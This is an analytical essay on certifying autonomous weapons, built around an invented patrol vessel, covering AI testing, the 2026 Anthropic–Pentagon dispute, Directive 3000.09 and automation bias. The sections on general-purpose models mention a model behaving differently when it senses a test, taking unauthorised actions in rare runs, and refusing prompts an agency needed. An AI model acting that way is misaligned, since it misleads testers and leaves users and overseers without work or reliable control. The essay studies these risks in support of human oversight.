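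She therefore wants certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate. Separately, the manufacturer and the armed service would prove that the weapon has better odds than a human of identifying and engaging such a target. She thinks that the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings. Against moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to be significantly better than humans in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to events and respecting the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever achieved this, she argues, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

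Both levels are necessary. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse, so a more accurate bomb would not have prevented the deaths.

Comparing a weapon with humans is fairer than demanding perfection, but the navy would then have to test humans too. Suppose lieutenants go through the same 600 encounters as the vessel and wrongfully fire in three, while the vessel makes no errors. If the lieutenants and the vessel were equally prone to error, all three mistakes would still be the lieutenants' about one time in eight. So the trials do not convincingly show that the vessel is better than officers who err once in 200 encounters, and showing that it is better than good officers would take many more encounters.

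A driving examiner needs much less evidence, often under an hour of it, because they know what people are like. They can assume without checking that someone who stops for a child in a school uniform will also stop for a child in a costume. Testers cannot assume this of a learned network, as the misidentified school bus shows. Cummings concedes that engineers cannot predict when a vision algorithm will misidentify something, and do not know how to test such systems for errors. Her account implies that nobody in 2019 could have certified a learned system for the patrol vessel's job, and she wanted humans to keep identifying moving targets.

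Her judgement of computer vision is now several years old. In 2024, Cools and Maathuis reported significant improvements in object recognition, but continuing difficulties in complex environments and in testing autonomous weapons for reliability. They add that software has no practical way to imitate the qualitative judgements involved in proportionality. A test of those judgements would be hard to mark anyway, because reasonable officers can disagree about how much civilian harm a particular target justifies, whereas there is usually a right answer about whether a boat is hostile.

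Drivers also have a reason to be careful after the examination, because they can lose their licences, and they keep learning from near misses. Withdrawing the vessel's certificate would protect fishermen from it but would not give the vessel a motive to improve.

### Testing general-purpose models

The patrol vessel's software does one job, but general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, respond to almost any request a user can put into words. With access to other software, they can also carry out long tasks without ongoing direction. No list of trials can come close to covering everything people might use them for.

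The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the US military tests Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Before a new Claude model enters operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and give it prompts that mimic real tasks. They compare its responses with established baselines and with what humans do. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these evaluations. A deployed model does not change, and a new model replaces the old one completely, so evaluators have to test each one afresh.

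Like hired boats, prompts that mimic real tasks are only as realistic as testers can make them. A language model could also respond to small signs that it is in a test, even without any intention to deceive. If developers had corrected its behaviour mainly in artificial exercises, it might have learned to behave well in situations that resemble them.

Rare lapses can mislead testers even if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose that in one run out of fifty, a model takes actions its users have not authorised. Testers who run it often enough will probably notice before release, but anyone who saw only clean runs would wrongly expect it to keep to its limits in use.

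On the patrol vessel, the operating limits would be the equivalent of authorised scope. Engineers could enforce some of these limits with separate code, for example by locking the gun whenever the vessel leaves its patrol area. They could not enforce a ban on firing at fishing boats this way, because the software would first have to recognise a fishing boat.

According to the court order, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also had trouble with a model that didn't suit its needs. In 2025 it used the commercial version of Claude, not the version adapted for national security users, and the model refused some of its prompts. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently. A model can therefore behave as its makers intended for most customers and still fail a particular one. On an armed vessel, an unexpected refusal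 could let a real attacker through.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude in classified work, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, and complained that the Pentagon's new contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on either issue (*Fortune*, "Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands", 2026).

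Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, a narrower class than the directive's. He did not reject such weapons on principle and said they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that without proper oversight they could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

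In an email to the Pentagon in January, Amodei had said the limits were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. His public statement gives no error rates, so outsiders have to trust the company on much of this. Calling its own product unfit for a use its customer wants goes against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, but the company also has a reputation for caution to protect.

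The Pentagon's argument is mainly about who decides. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the request "simple" and "common-sense" and said that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei denies this in his statement and maintains that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

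WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) reports on a podcast in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk. He gave the example of the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous response in space would carry little risk. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'* quotes a later interview in which he compared Anthropic to an aircraft manufacturer trying to tell the Pentagon where it may fly.

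Michael's missile example is persuasive largely because hardly anything that approaches the United States through space at such speed is civilian, so even software with a fairly high false alarm rate would seldom hit anything innocent. The laser is a harder case, because friendly aircraft also fly near bases, and air defences have shot them down before. Neither example shows that a general-purpose model could safely pick out attackers among fishing boats. Amodei's statement treats fully autonomous weapons as a single class, so it does not explain why a model that is too unreliable for a crowded coast must also be too unreliable for missile defence.

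A language model may be the wrong tool for either job. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models in autonomous weapons, and that this was one reason the Pentagon was not using them in that way or discussing it. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed more about who should decide when Claude was ready than about whether it was ready.

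Horowitz would leave that decision to the armed forces, because nobody has a stronger interest in weapons that work. This argument is convincing for a weapon that might fail against an enemy or turn on its own side, but less convincing for one that occasionally sinks a fishing boat, because the people who die did not choose the weapon.

The Pentagon also worries about a model that fails to act. Michael said that he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Michael's supporting memo warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a deployed model, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In August the court ruled that the designation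 was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism.

In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the court did not require hostile intent. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

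Changing suppliers would free the Pentagon from Anthropic's terms. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies in classified systems. But Amodei's claim was about frontier models in general, so if he is right, the replacements are not reliable enough for these weapons either.

Anthropic says it fears a weapon that fires when it should not, and the Pentagon says it fears a system that fails when troops need it. The patrol vessel can make both errors, and engineers who make it slower to fire on fishermen will usually make it slower to fire on attackers too. Testers can use trials to estimate how often it makes each error, but before accepting the vessel, someone in the navy has to decide how much risk to fishermen to accept in order to stop an attack.

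## What commissioning a system authorises

Trials give the navy an estimate of how often the patrol vessel will fire on a fishing boat. When the navy commissions the vessel, it decides whether that rate is acceptable, in which waters and for how long. An identifiable person needs to make this decision, so that an inquiry has someone to question. The decision needs to specify for the captain what the vessel may do, and it needs to expire, because software, shipping and enemies all change.

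### The American approval procedure

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must check. Every American weapon goes through testing and review. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains that autonomous weapons without an exemption also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering must also approve development, and its head of acquisition must also approve fielding.

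Before development, these officials ask whether the design leaves commanders and operators enough room for judgement, and whether the planned tests are demanding enough given the harm a failure could do. Before fielding, they want evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, that trained operators can understand its controls, and that lawyers have approved it.

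The evidence has to include verification and validation. Engineers verify software by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. Suppose the specification requires the vessel to treat any boat approaching at more than 25 knots as hostile. Software that follows this rule could pass verification and still sink a boat that was rushing a sick fisherman to help.

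The weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The directive gives no figures for either limit, so someone has to supply them for each weapon and mission. A vessel without a link cannot get further instructions, so it must break off once it reaches a limit.

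Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases, such as Phalanx. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the field. Describing the patrol vessel as merely defending itself would not make it exempt, because it goes looking for hostile craft and nobody supervises it when the link is down. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

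The directive is stricter about lost links for weapons with less autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not choose new targets after it loses contact. An autonomous weapon may do so if it stays within its limits and the officials approved it for that use. The rule makes sense as a way to stop semi-autonomous weapons from becoming autonomous by accident, but the fishermen's protection from an out-of-contact vessel then depends on what the officials decide.

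Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but set no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch considered the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The Pentagon was still saying little about individual reviews in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

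### What changed in 2026

In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. The White House ordered an update on 5 June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and the 90-day deadline passed in early September. No new text seems to have become public since.

The memorandum requires the updated directive to be consistent with its rule that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct the patrol vessel after the link fails. A strict reading would therefore exclude every weapon that fights out of contact, which the president seems unlikely to have wanted from a memorandum about adopting AI faster. A looser reading would only require a navy to design the vessel to be controllable while the link works. Whoever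 updates the directive will have to choose between these readings or leave the choice to reviewers.

CSIS wants the update to cover targeting software as well as the weapon that delivers the force. Software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets to a whole fleet can also select and engage targets, and CSIS argues that reviewers should treat it as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a navy could review the patrol vessel carefully while a program ashore that no senior official had reviewed assigned its targets.

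A draft defence bill in Congress would write the review into law and require systems to allow human supervision, intervention and termination, and to keep records of how they selected targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. National Law Review lists a new Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the same organisation tests and deploys weapons, the people judging them will be those who want to use them, and their approval will be less convincing than that of independent testers.

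### What lawyers certify

The Article 36 review, one of Corn's three conditions for fielding autonomous weapons, applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and no international inspector checks them. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

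The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that users cannot direct it at a particular military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its expected use, since someone could misuse almost any weapon.

A rifle passes legal review easily because the soldier who aims it makes every distinction between military targets and civilians. The patrol vessel's software makes many of those distinctions, so the lawyers have to judge how well it does so and in what traffic. If they approve it for a strait where half of all contacts are hostile, their reasoning may not apply to a fishing coast where half of its alarms could be wrong. They also cannot determine in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate, because that depends on the target's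 value and on who is nearby that day.

| Step | What it certifies | What it leaves to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, validation and testing | The vessel met a stated standard in the conditions of the trials | Whether today's waters resemble those conditions |
| Legal review | The navy can use the vessel lawfully, at least in some circumstances | Whether these are such circumstances |
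| Senior review before fielding | Named officials accept the remaining risk for the stated tasks | Whether to send the vessel on this patrol, and with what orders |

The officials who sign these approvals may have to answer for them too, but their signatures do not make the captain's decisions.

### When an approval should end

A president can withdraw an officer's commission at any time, and an armed force should be able to withdraw a weapon's approval just as easily. Under Directive 3000.09, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved, but someone has to notice the difference. Moving the patrol vessel from the strait to the fishing coast might well require a new review, but a captain with orders to sail within days is badly placed to insist on one.

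The Pentagon may not monitor all of its AI systems once they are in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small and included tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, an armed force may not learn that an approval is out of date until after an accident.

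A fixed expiry date on an approval helps because it forces someone to review the decision. In a September memo about weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests indicated low or manageable risk. However, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. This gives approvers a reason to say yes when they are unsure. The rule may be sensible when drones are attacking a base, but it would be a poor model for approving a vessel that operates among fishing boats.

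In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon officials leading the new autonomous warfare project say that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which ones survive. Combat would certainly expose a vessel that misses attackers, but it would less reliably expose one that sinks a fishing boat, because an armed force may never learn who was on board.

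### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews have long worked under a weapons control status, which a higher commander sets and can change by radio within seconds. The table applies the three statuses to the patrol vessel.

| Status | What the crew may fire on | If the vessel cannot identify a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | It may fire |
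| Weapons tight | Only what they have positively identified as hostile | It may not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only attackers, in self-defence, or targets they have a formal order to engage | It may not fire unless the boat attacks or the captain orders it to |

"Weapons free" can work in airspace that civilian aircraft have left. Off a coast where people fish, it would violate the rule of distinction, because few fishing boats can identify themselves to a warship as friendly.

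"Weapons tight" protects the fishermen only if the identification is sound. If the vessel's own classification counts as positive identification, as many as half of the boats it fires on there could be civilian. Along with the status, the captain therefore needs to set a standard of evidence, such as a visible weapon and an attack already under way.

Even under "weapons hold", crews may still fire in self-defence. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, after the battery's system classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. The British board of inquiry concluded that the battery's rules did not adequately prevent a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and then shot down in self-defence. A navy could remove the self-defence exception for the patrol vessel, because it has no crew aboard to protect.

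### Deciding before the patrol

A commander can change a control status only over a working link. Devitt wants commanders to deliberate earlier and record their decisions in an advance control directive. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide.

Her argument starts from how long people need to think. Training can help people apply rules of thumb faster, but they can't hurry careful reasoning much. Some machines act too fast for people to reason carefully, while others act so rarely that the people watching them lose concentration. The patrol vessel is closer to the second kind, with weeks of inactivity followed by a critical minute.

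Before writing a directive, commanders would work with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. In simulations, engineers would slow down a fast system so that commanders could work through each decision, and speed up a long patrol so that its rare decisions came close together. Devitt offers this as a method and does not specify limits for any particular weapon.

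The medical comparison has a serious weakness, because patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas the captain would be writing one about the lives of other people, including fishermen who have not agreed to it. Even in medicine, Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argue in *Enough* (2004), living wills have largely failed, partly because people cannot foresee what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. They prefer a power of attorney, which appoints a person to decide when the time comes, and the naval equivalent would be to put a lieutenant on board to make the decisions.

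In one respect, though, the vessel's directive is easier to write than a patient's, because a patrol vessel usually has a safe default, which is not to fire. A doctor facing a case the patient did not foresee has no such default, since treating and not treating can both do grave harm.

### Limits in the software

A directive protects people only if the vessel cannot violate it. Engineers can place a small, separate program between the targeting software and the gun that allows a shot only if the vessel is inside its patrol area, the approval has not expired and the link is working.

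Such a program is easy to check, but it relies on accurate measurements. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could make the vessel register a position inside its patrol area when it was outside. The program should therefore compare the satellite position with an estimate based on the vessel's speed and heading, and lock the gun if the two do not match.

The program cannot recognise a fishing boat, but it can limit the damage when the targeting software misidentifies one. For example, the software might consistently mistake a local type of trawler for an attacker. If the program allows one engagement per patrol and then locks the gun until someone reviews the result, the vessel may sink one trawler but cannot fire on others before the review.

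### A directive for the patrol vessel

Here is a short directive that combines these methods. Like the vessel, it is invented.

1. The fleet commander issues this directive, and the captain carries it out. It covers software version 4.2 in the marked patrol area from 1 to 14 May. It lapses at once if anyone changes the targeting software.
2. The vessel may track, hail and warn any craft.
3. While the link works, the vessel may fire on a craft that is firing on it or on a ship under its protection. It must alert the captain and wait 15 seconds for a veto. It may fire on any other craft only with the captain's approval.
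4. If the link is silent for ten seconds, the vessel locks its gun. There is no exception for self-defence.
5. It then turns on its lights, broadcasts a warning that it is out of contact, keeps clear of other craft and returns slowly to a rendezvous point. If a craft blocks its way, it stops.
6. If it detects people in the water, it releases a life raft and transmits their position on every radio that still works.
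7. If the link returns, the gun stays locked until the captain has checked the vessel's log and sent an authenticated order to unlock it.
8. The captain reports every mistaken "hostile" verdict to the fleet commander, even if the vessel did not fire.

The fishing boat would survive under this directive. In the original case, the navy either allowed the vessel to fire without a link or forgot to forbid it, and an inquiry should establish which.

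The fourth clause lets any enemy with a good jammer disarm the vessel, then board it or tow it away. The navy would lose an expensive machine, but no sailor would die. On a crewed vessel, a lieutenant following the same rule would have to let the crew be killed. Because nobody is aboard, the navy can accept risks for the fishermen's sake that it could not fairly impose on a crew.

The potential loss is greater if the vessel is protecting a crewed ship. The navy could then send a crewed escort as well, or let the vessel fire without a communications link only in a zone closed to civilian traffic. A closed zone is safer, but a fishing boat with a dead engine could still drift into it.

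### Whether the vessel may refuse an order

The directive specifies when the vessel must not fire based on its own assessment. Suppose instead that the link is working and the captain orders the vessel to fire on survivors clinging to a wreck. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* uses firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, and a lieutenant would have to refuse the captain's order.

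Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard (2021) ask in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* whether a future military robot should also refuse orders, and suggest a framework for when it might. They compare refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which takes over to correct a pilot's mistake. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the order. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

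Their best argument is that armed forces would lose a check on atrocities. Anyone who wants to commit one has usually needed other people's help, and some of those people refuse. At My Lai in 1968, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were about to kill. A fleet that fires on whatever its commander chooses has nobody like Thompson. A refusal built into the vessel would only be a block that engineers had written beforehand, and it would not replace his conscience, but the survivors in the water would still benefit from it.

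The first argument against letting the vessel block orders it classifies as unlawful is that it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the vessel blocks 95% of unlawful orders but also 2% of lawful ones. It will then block about 20 lawful orders for each unlawful one. Some of those lawful orders will be to stop an attack on a friendly ship. The vessel may also lack information that makes an order lawful, such as an intelligence report that a boat with fishing nets is carrying explosives.

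MCAS, the anti-stall software on the Boeing 737 MAX, also illustrates this danger. In 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor on each of two aircraft indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The crews could not overcome the software, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

An enemy would also try to cause refusals. If the vessel will not fire on a boat that displays a red cross, some attackers will paint red crosses on their boats, even though doing so is a war crime.

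NSPM-11 calls for the updated Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it forbids arrangements that let a company disable a system that troops depend on. A refusal rule that a contractor wrote without telling the navy would clearly violate this policy, but one that the navy wrote and approved would not. The navy's rule would be an earlier order from a higher commander, and would limit the captain in the same way as rules of engagement.

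The most defensible rule would let the vessel block an order to fire only in a few cases that its sensors can recognise fairly well, such as people in the water, and refer the order to a second officer with authority to confirm or cancel it. The vessel should never be able to block an order to cease fire. Two officers determined to commit a crime could still do so, but they would have to act together and leave a record. The rule does not apply to the original sinking, because the captain gave no order.

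### Commissioning the vessel as an officer

If the vessel can block an order as a lieutenant would, someone may suggest giving it a lieutenant's commission. A legal reason to consider this is that an uncrewed vessel fits awkwardly into the definition of a warship in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The definition requires a commissioned officer in command, whose name is on the service list, and a crew under military discipline. But many lawyers think an officer ashore can command the vessel remotely, and a commission would still not give it a crew.

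An oath can help a lieutenant resist temptation, but reciting one would not change which boats the vessel fires on. Engineers have to build in any limit they want it to observe.

Rank determines who obeys whom. A vessel with a lieutenant's rank could give orders to an ensign, who could face trial for disobeying them, though the vessel would owe the ensign no duty in return. A rank without the authority to give orders is only an honour, like that of the penguin at Edinburgh Zoo that Norway's royal guard has promoted to major general.

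Court-martial makes even less sense for a vessel that has nothing to lose. The navy can switch it off or scrap it, but it does the same with any defective equipment. A trial could do harm if it led the public to blame the vessel and overlook the people who had approved it.

A commission publicly identifies who gave the authority and makes clear that they can take it back, and this part does transfer well. The navy could publish a similar document for the vessel, addressed to the captain and the fleet commander, who, unlike the vessel, can owe the duties it describes.

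### The demand for a human decision

Many critics think a person should approve every lethal engagement, however careful the directive is. Devitt quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote in 2012 that a legitimate process needs a human who verifies the target, has time to deliberate, is trained and informed, and is accountable. Some critics also argue that killing people through a process that cannot understand the value of a life violates their dignity, even if the process makes fewer mistakes.

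In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same conclusion. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but that a machine should not make the decision, because it matches patterns and cannot judge what a child crouching by a road is doing.

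His story is better evidence for accountability than for accuracy, since a careful human with excellent sources still got it wrong. Ramos also limits his argument to close combat on the ground, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. The patrol vessel is at sea, but in cluttered waters, and a boat coming straight at it presents much the same problem as the child by the road.

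The military reply is mainly about speed and communications. The targeting doctrine that Life.ru described second-hand does exist. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems" but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. CSIS points out that most uncrewed weapons become useless when an enemy cuts their links. People are also scarce, and CSIS estimates that a single small attack drone in Ukraine or Russia takes three to six people to operate, which makes it hard to field such weapons in very large numbers.

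These are strong reasons against requiring approval for every shot at an incoming missile, but they are much weaker for the patrol vessel. A fishing boat takes minutes to arrive, one captain can watch several vessels, and if the link fails, the vessel can hold its fire without risking a crew. If human approval were required, the navy would lose some vessels and perhaps let some attackers escape. Approval also achieves little if the captain merely agrees with whatever the screen shows.

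The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. This differs from requiring approval of every shot. A missile-defence gun could remain legal under such a treaty, but the patrol vessel might not, because nobody can confidently predict how its software will classify an unfamiliar boat.

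States argued over such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

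States agreed on a two-year mandate for government experts to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* thought the mandate was watered down. It still goes further than the outcome of the previous review conference in 2021, when states agreed only to spend ten days of the following year considering proposals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

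Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as other states did to ban anti-personnel landmines. They would probably have enough support, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine ban.

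## When a commander should defer to the system, and how well commanders judge this

Requiring a human to approve attacks protects fishermen only if the human overrules the machine when it is wrong. Suppose the link to the patrol vessel holds this time. The vessel classifies an approaching boat as hostile, but on the camera feed the captain sees men at the stern with what looks like a net. The captain can defer to the vessel, which means letting its classification decide, or act on what the camera shows.

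### How much the captain's own evidence should count

Attackers can carry nets too, so what the captain sees isn't conclusive. Suppose a fishing boat is ten times as likely as an attacker to look this way. In the strait where half of all contacts are hostile, the vessel's trial figures made a "hostile" verdict 99.5% likely to be right, or odds of about 196 to 1. The captain's evidence divides those odds by ten, leaving 19.6 to 1, or about 95%. On the fishing coast, the verdict was only about 50% likely to be right, and dividing even odds by ten leaves 1 to 10, or about 9%. The captain should therefore still think an attack likely in the strait but unlikely on the coast, even though the vessel and the evidence are the same.

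Whether to fire also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that a wrongful sinking is nine times as bad as a missed attack, and let p be the probability that the boat is hostile. Firing then has an expected cost of 9(1 − p), and holding fire has an expected cost of p. Firing is the better choice only if:

p > 9(1 − p), which gives p > 90%

The table applies this to four stretches of water. The last column supposes that the captain sees something ten times likelier from an attacker.

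| Share of contacts that are hostile | Probability that the boat is hostile, given the verdict alone | With signs of fishing | With signs of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 91% | 51% | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 9% | 1% | 50% |

On the fishing coast, the vessel's verdict alone never raises the probability of an attack to 90%, so the captain should refuse permission to fire unless separate evidence points to an attack, even if no net is visible. In the strait, the captain would need evidence about 22 times more likely to come from a fishing boat than from an attacker to bring the probability below 90%.

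The weights are only illustrative. An officer protecting a crowded troopship would count a missed attack as far worse, and many people would refuse to trade fishermen's lives against a ship's safety in this way. Legally, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one under the 1977 Geneva Conventions protocol. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, has a similar presumption for protected vessels, including small coastal fishing boats. Neither text gives a percentage, so even if a captain in the strait is 95% sure and has passed the illustrative threshold, a court could still ask why the net did not raise a doubt.

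The calculation also assumes that the captain's evidence is new. If the software has already detected the net and still classified the boat as hostile, a captain who counts the net again will underestimate the danger. If the software ignores nets, the captain should count it in full. The captain therefore has to know what the vessel's classification is based on. A call from the harbour master, who recognises the boat, is better evidence because the vessel cannot have used it.

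Often the captain does not have to decide immediately. If a boat is several minutes away, the captain can have the vessel hail it, or change course to see whether the boat follows. An attacker and a fisherman will probably respond differently, and a captain who defers at once will not learn how the boat responds.

### Over-trust, under-trust and automation bias

A captain can begin to over-trust or under-trust the vessel, relying on it more or less than its reliability justifies, even if the vessel never changes. For example, a captain who moves from the strait to the fishing coast, where the alarms are less reliable, and trusts them as much as before has begun to over-trust them.

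Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence or without looking for any, is a common cause of over-trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the captain approves an attack on a boat with its nets out. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is better.

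A system's good record can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A captain who has seen the vessel classify boats correctly for months has good reason to rely on it more, but may also have stopped checking its classifications.

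### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

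Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time when an algorithm advised them, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

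About half of the advice was correct, and people who had guessed wrong should have switched when they received it, so switching is not in itself a bias. The curve is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it wrongly.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful look could settle the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, a cadet had about an 8% chance of following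 it and a civilian about 18%.

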